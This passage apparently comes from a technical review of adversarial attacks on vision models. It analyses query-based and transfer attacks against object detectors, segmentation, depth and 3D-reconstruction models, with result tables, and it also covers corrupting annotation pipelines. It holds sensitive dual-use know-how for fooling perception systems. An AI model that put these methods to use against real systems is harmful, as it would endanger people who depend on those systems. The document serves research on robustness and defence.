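The calculation also assumes exact scores. If the attacker learns only whether the loss rose or fell along each pattern, averaging still works, and the cosine drops by only about a fifth when q is much smaller than d. But if the victim model returns only a single label, the attacker often can't tell even whether the loss rose or fell.

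A fixed budget can also be much larger than the smallest perturbation that works. The common budget of 8 brightness levels is 24 to 33 times the median perturbation that ALMAProx needed on two ordinary Cityscapes models, so an attack may succeed even with a rather inaccurate direction. On image classifiers, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* cites an earlier finding that an attacker who recovers the signs of only the top 20 to 30% of gradient values can succeed on more than 70% of images.

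Finally, the calculation treats every gradient direction as equally likely. Real gradients have some structure, and query attacks depend on guessing it.

### Searching fewer directions

Most practical attacks search only a limited family of patterns, such as smooth waves, rectangles or stripes. Suppose the family contains k independent patterns, and let ρ be the share of the gradient's squared length that combinations of these patterns can reproduce. Even a perfect search within the family then reaches a cosine of only √ρ. With q random probes, the cosine is about

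s ≈ √ρ · √(q/(k + q))

Restricting the search to the family is better than searching all d values only if ρ > (k + q)/(d + q). For small q, the condition becomes ρ > k/d, so the family must hold more than its proportional share of the gradient's energy. This threshold rises with the number of probes, and an attacker with unlimited queries does best with no restriction.

A common family uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The attacker divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. If the search uses only the nine lowest frequencies, k/d is 9/64, or 14%. If these frequencies contain half of the gradient's energy, 10,000 probes on the 512 × 1024 image give a perturbation 6.8 times the optimal size, compared with 12.6 times without the restriction. If they contain only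 14%, the factor is 12.8, so the restriction doesn't help.

The families in this section differ enormously in size:

| What the attacker varies | Free values on a 512 × 1024 colour image |
|---|---|
| Every colour value | 1,572,864 |
| Nine lowest frequencies in each 8 × 8 block | 221,184 |
| A 64 × 64 colour grid, smoothly enlarged | 12,288 |
| Vertical stripes, one sign per column | 1,024 |

Some evidence from classifiers suggests that low-frequency perturbations are more effective than high-frequency ones. When *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* added noise to one frequency at a time, the loss of several ImageNet classifiers generally rose more at low frequencies than at high ones. The paper also compared starting patterns on ResNet-50, a standard classifier. A mostly low-frequency pattern needed an average ℓ2 size of 28.9 to change the label, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise.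 The gap in ℓ∞ size was wider, 0.078 compared with 0.363, partly because Gaussian noise contains occasional very large values.

The same paper found, however, that among the largest 2% of gradient values, the sign changed after about one value on average in convolutional networks and about two in transformers. Smooth patterns cannot match such rapid changes, so they miss part of what makes the exact gradient effective.

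The choice of family also determines what the finished perturbation looks like. A sum of vertical stripes still has vertical stripes, and a smoothly enlarged grid stays smooth. Clipping to the budget and taking signs add finer detail, but the original shapes usually remain visible. These shapes mostly reflect how the attacker searched, and only indirectly where the model is sensitive.

### Rectangles on object detectors

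Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, attacked detectors that return their final boxes with one confidence score each. This is difficult because detectors discard boxes that overlap a more confident one. If an attack removes the best box around a car, a discarded box may take its place. The attack therefore has to disturb the whole area around an object.

The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack proceeds as follows:

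1. Mark the parts of the image that probably contain objects. In the reported tests, Liang and colleagues took these areas from the victim's own boxes.
2. Choose random squares within these areas, each covering 5% of the image at first.
3. Raise the values in one half of each square and lower them in the other half, which produces two rectangles of opposite sign.
4. Add the squares to the current perturbation, clip it to the budget and query the victim.
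5. Keep the change if it improves the attack's objective, and otherwise discard it.

When the detector gives a box a score of at least 0.9, the attack tries to reduce that box's overlap with the correct box; otherwise it tries to lower the score. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct boxes and labels. The squares shrink during the search, and their number per query falls from four to one.

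Liang and colleagues tested their attack on 100 images from the COCO dataset, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (nearly 13 brightness levels) and at most 4,000 queries per image. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 1. The table compares their attack with NES and with Square Attack, an earlier method that places squares at random.

| Detector | No attack | NES | Square Attack | Rectangle Flip | Average queries, Rectangle Flip |
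|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 3,331 |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 3,500 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2,949 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3,395 |

NES, which searched all the colour values, barely affected the detectors within 4,000 queries, as expected for a search over so many dimensions. Both attacks with compact shapes did far more damage. Rectangles had a smaller advantage over plain squares, which were slightly more effective on FCOS.

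Another test on Faster R-CNN measured the effect of each part of the method. Placing squares anywhere in the image left an mAP of 0.28, and keeping them near objects lowered it to 0.26. Flipping half of each square brought it to 0.24, and adding several squares per query brought it to 0.21. Restricting the squares to object areas therefore added little damage, although it largely determined where the perturbation fell. Liang and colleagues chose this restriction after seeing white-box perturbations gather around the outlines and key points of objects, so their own perturbations aren't independent evidence of the same tendency.

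Three attacks that computed exact gradients from Faster R-CNN's weights still did more damage than the query attack. They left the model with an mAP between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the query attack.

### Stripes on segmentation models

An attacker who sees only the predicted class of each pixel cannot compute the usual loss, which requires class scores. The Discrete Linear Attack (DLA), from *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, uses mIoU instead. Computing mIoU requires a correct class map, but an attacker without one could presumably use the model's prediction on the clean image.

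DLA moves every colour value by the full budget, either up or down, and gives all the values in a row or column the same sign. It spends the first fifth of its queries on random stripes, alternating between horizontal and vertical ones, and keeps the pattern that lowers mIoU most. It then tries reversing the signs across the whole image, then in each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps each reversal that lowers mIoU further. These sections are bands parallel to the stripes, so the final perturbation is still striped.

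The attack was tested with a budget of 8 levels on 150 Cityscapes images and 250 images from ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

| Model | Cityscapes, no attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | ADE20K, no attack | 50 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 77.89 | 3.18 | 3.07 | 33.54 | 8.18 | 7.97 |
| PSPNet | 77.83 | 2.14 | 2.06 | 37.68 | 10.19 | 9.85 |
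| DeepLabV3 | 77.70 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 39.36 | 11.34 | 10.67 |
| SegFormer | 80.43 | 18.12 | 17.78 | 43.74 | 28.91 | 27.85 |
| MaskFormer | 73.91 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 45.50 | 12.14 | 12.14 |

Queries 51 to 200 made little difference. With SegFormer on Cityscapes, mIoU had already fallen to 18.89 after ten queries, only two of which were used to choose the stripes. The stripes themselves must therefore cause most of the damage, and adapting them to the image must add very little.

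The same study also gave every value its own random sign at the full 8 levels, which left PSPNet with an mIoU of 33.57 on Cityscapes after 50 queries. The striped perturbation, which is practically the same size under every norm, left it with 2.14, so the difference comes from arranging the signs in lines. The direction of the stripes also mattered. On Cityscapes, SegFormer's mIoU was 26.41 with horizontal stripes and 17.53 with vertical ones.

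The comparison with ordinary random search is less fair. Both attacks may change each value by up to eight levels, and DLA changes every value by the full eight from the first query. Random search changes each value by at most half a level per query, so a typical value has moved by only about two levels after 50 accepted steps.

The baseline result also gives some reason to doubt the size of the drops. After ten queries, its noise is typically less than one level, yet SegFormer's score fell from 80.43 to 59.22. Xie and colleagues found that randomly rearranged perturbations, also a kind of noise, had almost no effect on their segmentation network. Computing the clean and attacked scores differently could explain part of the fall. The ranking of the attacks would still hold, since DLA's score after ten queries was about 40 points lower than the baseline's.

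DLA is a query attack that does serious damage without needing thousands of queries, but its perturbation is nearly as large as the budget allows. It changes every value by 8 levels, except those near black or white, so the mean squared error is close to the maximum of 64.

### Low frequencies on 3D reconstruction

The attack that uses by far the most queries targets feed-forward models that build a 3D scene from photographs. These models use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids. They predict all the ellipsoids in one pass, and software can then render the scene from new viewpoints. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three such models without using their weights.

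The attacker sees the rendered images, which contain much more information than labels or boxes. To measure damage, the attacker has the scene rendered from the original camera positions and compares the results with the input photographs. A good reconstruction should reproduce these photographs, so the attacker needs no other reference. The loss combines mean squared error with LPIPS, which measures visual difference using a neural network's features.

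Both versions of AdvSplat search the nine lowest frequencies in each 8 × 8 block. The gradient-estimating version uses NES. In each round it draws 40 random low-frequency patterns, adds and subtracts each one, and averages the patterns, weighting each by the change in loss. It converts the estimate to pixels, takes its sign and moves every value by 2/255, like a step of PGD. Forty patterns give a very poor estimate of the gradient, so the attack relies on errors partly cancelling over many steps.

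The gradient-free version uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each round it draws 40 candidate perturbations from a normal distribution and ranks them by loss. The best 20 determine the centre and spread of the distribution for the next round, with the highest-ranked candidates counting most. Full CMA-ES also tracks how every pair of values varies together, which is impractical with so many values. Qiao and colleagues therefore keep only one variance per frequency coefficient.

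Over 10,000 rounds, these settings imply 400,000 forward passes for the gradient-free version and 800,000 for the gradient-estimating one, which tests each pattern in both directions. Qiao and colleagues call the attacks query-efficient, and their loss curves show that the low-frequency search ends with a higher loss than a pixel search with the same number of samples. But an attacker would still have to send a commercial service several hundred thousand requests to perturb two photographs. At a tenth of a second per pass, 800,000 passes would take about 22 hours.

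The next table shows LPIPS on the RE10K dataset with a budget of 8/255. A higher LPIPS means more damage. The white-box attack is PGD with 50 steps.

| Model | No attack | Gradient-estimating | Gradient-free | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 |

On DepthSplat, the gradient-estimating attack did almost as much damage as the white-box attack. The main disadvantage of not having the weights was the extra computation, with 800,000 forward passes instead of 50 gradient steps. The gap to the white-box attack was much wider on NoPoSplat, where the gradient-free attack worked better than the gradient-estimating one. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's larger capacity, which they say makes its gradient harder to estimate, but they do not test this explanation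 separately.

These figures need care because NoPoSplat and AnySplat work out the camera positions themselves. A white-box attack on them can shift the coordinate system of the whole scene, so the software renders it from the wrong viewpoint. This raises LPIPS even where the picture is intact.

Qiao and colleagues also varied the budget, using DepthSplat and a single scene from each of two datasets. The table again gives LPIPS.

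| Budget | RE10K, gradient-estimating | RE10K, gradient-free | DL3DV, gradient-estimating | DL3DV, gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.350 | 0.321 | 0.246 | 0.231 |
| 4/255 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.378 | 0.292 |
| 8/255 | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.406 |
| 16/255 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.521 |

Damage rose with the budget in every column, and the gradient-estimating version did more damage throughout. Peak signal-to-noise ratio changed less regularly. On the RE10K scene, the ratio under the gradient-estimating attack was 23.65 decibels at 2/255, which is better than DepthSplat's average of 21.09 on clean RE10K images. It fell to 5.96 at 4/255 and 4.38 at 8/255, then rose to 7.20 at 16/255. At this largest budget, the renderings were almost entirely white, and because the scene contains many nearly white pixels, the ratio improved even though the renderings were worse. The ratio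 collapsed between 2/255 and 4/255 on this scene, but the results can't establish a general threshold because they cover only one scene per dataset.

### Starting from a better guess

An attacker who wants to avoid detection or can pay for only a few queries cannot make hundreds of thousands of them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* therefore concentrates on the first pattern. Its method, DPAttack, uses only the model's final predictions and chooses that pattern before making any queries.

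DPAttack cuts the clean image into blocks and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise in which each frequency varies as much as it does in the image, and keeps only the sign of every value. In most photographs low frequencies vary most, so the result consists largely of patches in which neighboring values have the same sign. The attacker needs no surrogate model or training data for this.

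The search that follows treats each run of neighbouring values with the same sign as one unit. For an ImageNet picture with about 150,000 values, this leaves between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. The attack flips the signs of groups of units and keeps a flip if it lets a smaller perturbation fool the model. It stops once the perturbation fits the budget, which was 0.05 in the main tests on ImageNet classifiers.

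On dense tasks, the attacks targeted the detector Faster R-CNN and the segmentation model SAM. The version that always starts from the frequency-based pattern reached success rates of 43.5% against Faster R-CNN and 36.0% against SAM within 50 queries. Its median successful attack took six queries on either task. ADBA, which starts by raising every value equally, took a median of 29 queries for detection and 35 for segmentation.

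A median of six queries leaves little room for search, so most of the effect must have come from the first pattern, much as with DLA's stripes. With 1,000 queries, the frequency-based start still led ADBA by more than 31 percentage points on detection and 24.5 on segmentation.

### Attacking without knowing the prompt

A query attack is also harder when the victim's task depends on a prompt the attacker cannot see. In visual in-context learning, a user gives the model an example photograph and a coloured segmentation of it, and the model colours a new photograph in the same way. The example determines which objects the model marks and in which colours. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (Hu, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can query such a model with his own examples but does not know which example the user will choose.

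The attacker first obtains an ordinary segmentation of the target photograph, then uses the photograph and its segmentation as the example for all further queries. This makes the search depend less on the content of an unrelated picture. Hu and colleagues gave the attack two possible goals. Color Hijack pushes the output colours of objects towards the background colour, which makes the objects disappear. Task Hijack pushes the colours of separate objects towards one shared colour, so that software reading the output can no longer distinguish the objects.

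The search varies a grid of 64 × 64 colour values, enlarges it smoothly to 448 × 448 pixels and applies it only in and around the objects in the clean segmentation. The attacker therefore adjusts 12,288 values instead of 602,112. In each of 600 rounds, the attack tests 32 random patterns of plus and minus signs, each in both directions, and then checks the updated image, for a total of 39,000 queries per photograph. Hu and colleagues used budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They saved each attacked image as a PNG file before the final test, so the perturbation had to remain effective after rounding.

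On the model SegGPT, Color Hijack with a randomly chosen example left 91.8% of the objects' foreground visible when the model later received unseen examples. Using the photograph as its own example reduced this to 15.5%. The image, search method and query budget were the same, so what the attacker doesn't know about the prompt can matter as much as the missing gradient.

This perturbation is also local, because a mask confines it to the neighbourhood of the objects. The attacker obtained the mask from a single output image, without needing weights or gradients.

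Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of using the attacked outputs as training data. They labelled photographs with a publicly available pipeline based on visual in-context learning and trained a YOLO segmentation model on the resulting annotations. When Color Hijack corrupted 30% of the annotations, the model's mean average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.761 to 0.281.

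## Attacks computed on other models and how well they transfer

Whether a perturbation computed on a surrogate also fools the victim depends on how far the two models are sensitive to the same changes.

### The cost of a borrowed gradient

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss and h the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. If the attacker moves along h, the perturbation has to be 1/s times the optimal ℓ2 size, as in a query attack, where s is now the cosine of the angle between g and h. Even a poor surrogate can save the attacker many queries. With a cosine of 0.1, the perturbation has to be ten times the optimal size, but reaching that cosine by estimating the gradient from random patterns would take about 32,000 queries on a 512 × 1024 image.

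Under an ℓ∞ budget, only the signs of h matter. Let a be the share of the victim's summed absolute gradient that lies on colour values where g and h have the same sign. The perturbation ε·sign(h) raises the victim's loss through those values and lowers it through the others:

change in the victim's loss ≈ ε·a·‖g‖₁ − ε·(1 − a)·‖g‖₁ = ε·(2a − 1)·‖g‖₁

To first order, an attacker who has the victim's weights and can change each pixel value by at most ε can raise the loss by ε·‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the image. An attacker who uses the gradient signs of a surrogate model needs an ε that is 1/(2a − 1) times as large to get the same increase, where a is the share of ‖g‖₁ at pixel values where the two models' gradients have the same sign. That is twice as large if a is 75%, and ten times as large if it is 55%. At 50%, the perturbation has no first-order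 effect on the loss.

Because the models are not linear, a larger perturbation does not always transfer better, and extra PGD steps can reduce transfer. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, and later gradients can favour patterns that only the surrogate uses. Suppose that raising one colour value increases both models' losses with a slope of 1 through a pattern they share, but lowers the surrogate's loss with a slope of 0.5 through a pattern that only the surrogate uses. The total slope on the surrogate is 0.5, so PGD raises the value. Once the surrogate misclassifies most pixels that depend on the shared pattern, that pattern's slope on the surrogate may drop to 0.2 if the attack gives fooled pixels little weight. The total is then −0.3, so PGD lowers the value again, which increases the surrogate's loss a little further but reduces the victim's.

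An attack can overfit to the surrogate model it was computed on. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this with overfitting in ordinary training, where the surrogate corresponds to the training data and the victim model to the test data. A larger perturbation budget can compensate for an imperfect direction, but it doesn't stop the attack from fitting the surrogate's peculiarities.

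Their measurements help to separate the two effects. They attacked DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone on Pascal VOC, using a limit of 8 levels and ten steps for the iterative attacks, then tested the attacked images on two other models. The table gives mIoU in per cent and perturbation sizes as root-mean-square changes in brightness levels. The sizes are approximate because they are converted from average peak signal-to-noise ratios.

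| Attack | Size | Surrogate | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 65.1 |
| DAG | 1.3 | 12.7 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| PGD | 2.6 | 9.4 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| PGD with random resizing | 2.6 | 9.5 | 29.3 | 50.4 |
| Momentum | 5.8 | 8.6 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| Momentum, resizing and smoothing | 5.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
| FGSM | 7.9 | 34.0 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

Random resizing rescales and pads the image before the gradient is computed. It did not change the size of the perturbation or the damage to the surrogate, yet the ResNet-101 model's score fell by another 13 points, so the improvement must come from a better perturbation direction. Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so more values reach the edge of the budget. It also transfers well, but its perturbation is more than twice as large as PGD's, so the reason is harder to identify.

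DAG made the smallest perturbation and transferred worst. It stops attacking pixels once the source model misclassifies them, which leaves no margin when fooling the victim model takes a slightly larger change. He et al. describe a trade-off between transfer and the strength of the perturbation. With resizing, an attacker can sometimes improve one without worsening the other, and the FGSM results show that a large perturbation alone doesn't ensure transfer.

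### Why dense models are hard to transfer between

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the backbone. Cai and colleagues ran PGD on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, using Cityscapes images and a budget of 8 levels. The attack left an mIoU of 3.43% on that model, 5.05% on DeepLabV3, which has a different head but the same type of backbone, and 24.18% on PSPNet with the deeper ResNet-101. Developers usually start both PSPNet and DeepLabV3 from weights trained on ImageNet, so two models with a ResNet-50 backbone may share many learned filters as well as a design.

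Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. In tests by He and colleagues, perturbations computed with PGD on DeepLabV3 lowered the mIoU of FCN with a VGG16 backbone from about 65 to 57, while those computed on FCN lowered DeepLabV3's mIoU from about 75 to 20. The perturbations from FCN had about twice the mean squared error under the same budget, which may explain part of the difference.

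Architectures also differ in how their context modules relate a pixel's label to the surrounding scene. PSPNet pools its features over regions of several sizes, while the DeepLab models use filters with gaps in them to cover a wide area. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that context also helps a model recover from an attack, because a rider, for example, is evidence for the motorcycle underneath. When they removed the background from the images, their attack became considerably more successful. This supports their argument, but the predictions could also be fragile because an object on an empty background is unlike the images the models learned from.

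Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, but object detectors may not share a common loss. Faster R-CNN sums losses for its box proposals, final boxes and labels, while the YOLO detectors have no proposal stage and so no proposal loss. Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss in a targeted attack was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so an attacker who simply adds the two losses is in effect attacking only YOLOv3.

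### An ensemble with balanced losses

A perturbation that fools several models at once has less opportunity to fit the peculiarities of any one of them. To make this work for detectors, Cai and colleagues first give each of the N surrogates a weight:

αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (N·Lᵢ)

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and both weighted losses become 30.5. Equal losses don't guarantee gradients of equal strength, but neither model now dominates merely because of its scale. The attack then uses the victim's answers to adjust the weights:

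1. Run PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses.
2. Send the perturbed image to the victim and stop if the attack has succeeded.
3. Otherwise raise or lower one weight by a fixed step and compute a new perturbation.
4. Keep the value of that weight that gives the lowest victim loss, and move on to the next weight.

This query attack adjusts only one number per surrogate. The few directions it can try are far better than random ones because they come from trained models. However, step 4 works only if the victim model returns enough information to compute a loss.

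In the detector tests, the attacker had to make the victim label one object as a category that it had not detected in the image. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The table shows the success rate in per cent, averaged over five victims (RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR) on 500 images from Pascal VOC. Budgets are in brightness levels, and reweighting used up to five queries. The context-aware attack is an earlier method that tries a series of prepared attack plans.

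| Attack | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.8 | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| Reweighting only | 24.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Balancing only | 27.9 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
| Balancing and reweighting | 48.7 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
| Context-aware attack | 27.2 | 43.2 | 49.4 |

Tripling the budget of the unbalanced attack raised its success rate from 9.8% to 19.1%. With balanced losses, the attack reached 27.9% at the smallest budget. Adding five queries to the balanced attack at a budget of 10 raised its success rate about as much as tripling the budget without queries. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered at least as much as its size.

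The full attack succeeded 57.4% of the time on FreeAnchor at a budget of 10, but only 29.0% on DETR, a transformer. At a budget of 30, these rates rose to 83.0% and 58.8%. Using more surrogates also helped. With five surrogates and five queries, the average success rate was 67.7% at a budget of 10, about the same as with two surrogates at a budget of 20. Faster R-CNN alone averaged 28.7%, much better than the unbalanced pair that included it.

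For segmentation, Cai and colleagues used up to six surrogates, all with ResNet-50 backbones, and a perturbation budget of 8 levels. The surrogates' losses were already similar, so balancing them mattered less. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes in per cent. Dynamic scaling is an earlier transfer attack that varies the image's scale while computing the perturbation.

| Attack | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
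|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.92 | 79.12 | 78.28 | 77.12 |
| PGD on PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 3.43 | 5.05 | 24.18 | 25.74 |
| Dynamic scaling, same surrogate | 0.82 | 1.36 | 8.04 | 9.00 |
| Two surrogates, no queries | 5.07 | 5.19 | 8.32 | 8.74 |
| Six surrogates, no queries | 3.62 | 4.02 | 4.91 | 4.84 |
| Six surrogates, 20 queries | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.09 |

None of the surrogates had a ResNet-101 backbone, but using two of them was enough to bring PSPNet with ResNet-101 down to 8.32% within the same budget. Perturbation directions that work on both backbones must therefore exist, and PGD on a single surrogate largely missed them. This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from overfitting rather than a lack of common weaknesses. With 20 queries, the ensemble attack also did more damage to PSPNet with ResNet-50 than PGD did using that model's own weights, a result that reflects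 the weakness of plain PGD as much as the strength of transfer.

The targeted version of the attack was much harder. The attacker had to change the largest class in the scene, often road or building, into one that the model considered very unlikely. With five surrogates and no queries, the attack changed only 23.88% of the chosen pixels in PSPNet with ResNet-101, and 20 queries raised this to 69.09%.

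Perturbations computed only on detectors had little effect on segmentation models, and vice versa. When Cai and colleagues combined two surrogate detectors with two surrogate segmentation models, a single perturbation succeeded 60 to 70% of the time against both a detector and a segmentation model at a budget of 10, and more than 80% of the time at 20. An ensemble takes more memory and computation than a single surrogate, and they acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the attacker can't obtain a diverse set of models.

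### Moving the target to the middle of the network

An attacker with only one surrogate can reduce overfitting by changing what the attack tries to disrupt. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *FSPGD*, ignore the surrogate's class scores and attack the features in the middle of its backbone. Their loss has two parts:

- The external part is the average cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked feature vector at each location. Lowering it moves the features away from their original values.
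- The internal part compares locations within the attacked image. It considers only pairs whose clean features have a cosine above 0.5, such as two wheels of the same bicycle, and lowers their similarity.

The attack starts with the internal part and gradually shifts the weight to the external part. It needs no labels. The printed algorithm adds the gradient step, which would raise the similarities, so an implementation has to subtract it.

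The next table shows mIoU on Pascal VOC in per cent. The surrogate is PSPNet with ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget is 8 levels. The last three rows show results for the attack applied at different depths of the backbone.

| Attack | Surrogate | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 59.8 |
| PGD | 7.7 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 45.7 |
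| SegPGD | 5.4 | 54.1 | 59.0 | 45.4 |
| CosPGD | 1.8 | 56.6 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| FSPGD, early layer | 11.4 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| FSPGD, middle layer | 3.4 | 22.3 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| FSPGD, late layer | 1.9 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 42.2 |

CosPGD was the strongest attack on the surrogate but did slightly less damage to the victims than ordinary PGD. Its better weighting of pixels helps an attacker who has the victim's weights, but it did not improve transfer here. The late-layer attack overfitted to the surrogate even more clearly, leaving it with a score of 1.9% while DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 still scored 72.0%. Attacking the middle layer instead left the surrogate's score slightly higher but the victim's 55 points lower.

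Park and colleagues attribute their method's success partly to disrupting the relations between similar objects, but in their results this had a small effect. The external part alone left the three victim models at 24.8%, 18.1% and 20.0%, so the internal part contributed less than three points on any of them. Most of the improvement seems to come from attacking the middle of the network.

They chose the layer by its average score on Pascal VOC, including scores on the victim models, which a real attacker could not do. But tuning on the victims can't explain the whole effect, because the method kept its advantage on Cityscapes, where it left the three victims at 5.0%, 3.2% and 10.9%, compared with 21.4%, 22.0% and 27.4% for PGD.

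### Hiding most of the image

SegTrans keeps the usual cross-entropy loss and changes the input. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and sets everything else to black. In each round, it makes five such images and sums their gradients. Much of the context is missing from each image, and the missing parts keep changing, so the perturbation can rely less on how the surrogate combines information from the entire scene.

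Song, Zhou and colleagues report how far each attack lowered mIoU on Pascal VOC. The table shows the mIoU left after each attack, in per cent, calculated from those drops. All surrogates have ResNet-50 backbones, and the victim is DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, which scores 75.62% without an attack.

| Surrogate | Surrogate after SegTrans | Victim after SegTrans | Victim after PGD | Victim after momentum attack | Victim after Cai and colleagues' attack |
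|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 1.16 | 13.02 | 37.69 | 24.52 | 25.71 |
| PSPNet | 5.18 | 17.53 | 36.60 | 25.94 | 27.38 |
| DeepLabV1 | 1.20 | 14.10 | 39.36 | 25.72 | 31.58 |

SegTrans damaged the victim far more than the other attacks did, but it also used a much larger perturbation, even though every attack had the same budget of 8 levels. With FCN as the surrogate, the peak signal-to-noise ratios correspond to mean squared errors of about 57 for SegTrans, 39 for the momentum attack and 11 for both PGD and the ensemble attack. Perturbation size probably explains some of SegTrans's advantage over PGD, but it can't explain why the ensemble attack did nearly as much damage as the momentum attack with less than a third of its mean squared error.

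The comparison with the ensemble attack is also weak because it lists only one surrogate for each result, so it is unclear how many surrogates that attack could use.

Song, Zhou and colleagues also say that the choice of surrogate makes little difference, but this holds only when the backbone stays the same. When the attack was computed on FCN, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone kept an mIoU of 40.59% if FCN used MobileNet, 13.02% if it used ResNet-50 and 2.06% if it used ResNet-101. Masking reduces this dependence on the backbone but does not remove it.

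### When a larger perturbation transfers less

In the ensemble tests, a larger budget always raised the average success rate. SegTrans also did more damage as its budget grew from 2 to 32 levels. This fits the linear approximation, under which a larger step along a partly shared direction should affect the victim model more.

In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) attacked networks that estimate depth from one photograph, to try to make whole street scenes appear 5% or 10% closer or farther away. Each perturbation took 500 gradient steps, with ℓ∞ limits from 0.002 to 0.02 on images scaled from 0 to 1, or about half a brightness level to five levels in an 8-bit image. Monodepth and its successor Monodepth2 have similar architectures and losses, yet perturbations computed on one became less effective on the other as the limit rose.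 Perturbations did not transfer at all between these models and PackNet, which uses 3D convolutions.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the larger perturbations overfit the surrogate. This is plausible because a larger limit gives the attack more ways to reach its exact target, including some that work only on the surrogate.

Their measure of success could also contribute. They report the relative error between the victim's prediction and the desired depth map, so a perturbation that badly distorts the victim's depth map without bringing it near the target counts as a failure, even though it might satisfy an untargeted attacker. The result therefore shows that control over the victim's output became worse, not necessarily that the damage became smaller.

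Another test supports the idea that the models have weaknesses in common. Wong and colleagues added a perturbation for Monodepth to one for Monodepth2. At the smallest limit on perturbation size, the sum fooled both models almost as well as the separate perturbations did, but it became less effective at larger limits. The linear approximation would predict this, because small effects add up while larger ones begin to interfere.

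Wong and colleagues then computed one perturbation on both depth models together. At every limit, it worked as well on each model as a perturbation made for that model alone. They conclude that the models share a space of vulnerable directions. Because the joint attack used both models' weights, it shows that one perturbation can fool both, but not that the same perturbation would fool a third depth model. They proposed attacking many models at once to improve transfer, and later ensemble results support this for detection and segmentation.

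### A known backbone or model, but an unknown head or prompt

An attacker is in a much better position if they know the public backbone a developer used, even if they don't know the head trained on it. The attack on DINOv2 by Silva and colleagues makes the attention weights in the transformer's last layer as different as possible from the original ones. These weights determine how much each image patch contributes to the features of every other patch. The attack also moves the final features, called embeddings, away from their original values.

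Attacking attention did more damage on dense tasks than attacking embeddings. With the larger of the two DINOv2 models that Silva and colleagues tested, attacking embeddings alone raised the depth error from 0.46 to 1.07, while attacking attention alone raised it to 1.35. For segmentation, the embedding attack left an mIoU of 0.044 and the attention attack 0.010. This fits the idea that relations between parts of an image matter more to a depth or class map than to a single label.

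The attack's success depends on having the right backbone. Silva and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On Flickr30K, the attack prevented CLIP from ranking a correct caption first for 99.1% of the images. When they applied perturbations computed on CLIP's transformer to two other image-text models and to a version of CLIP with a convolutional backbone, the success rate was between 2.4% and 6.4%. An attack on a shared backbone is closer to a white-box attack without the last step than to transfer between separate models.

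An attacker who knows the whole model may also not know what prompt the user will give it. SAM3, a successor of SAM, accepts a noun phrase as well as points and boxes, and marks every object that matches. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* avoids the need to know the prompt by attacking the image encoder. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, say that such attacks weaken when the prompt contains a lot of information, and that attacks built for one type of prompt lose much of their effect on others.

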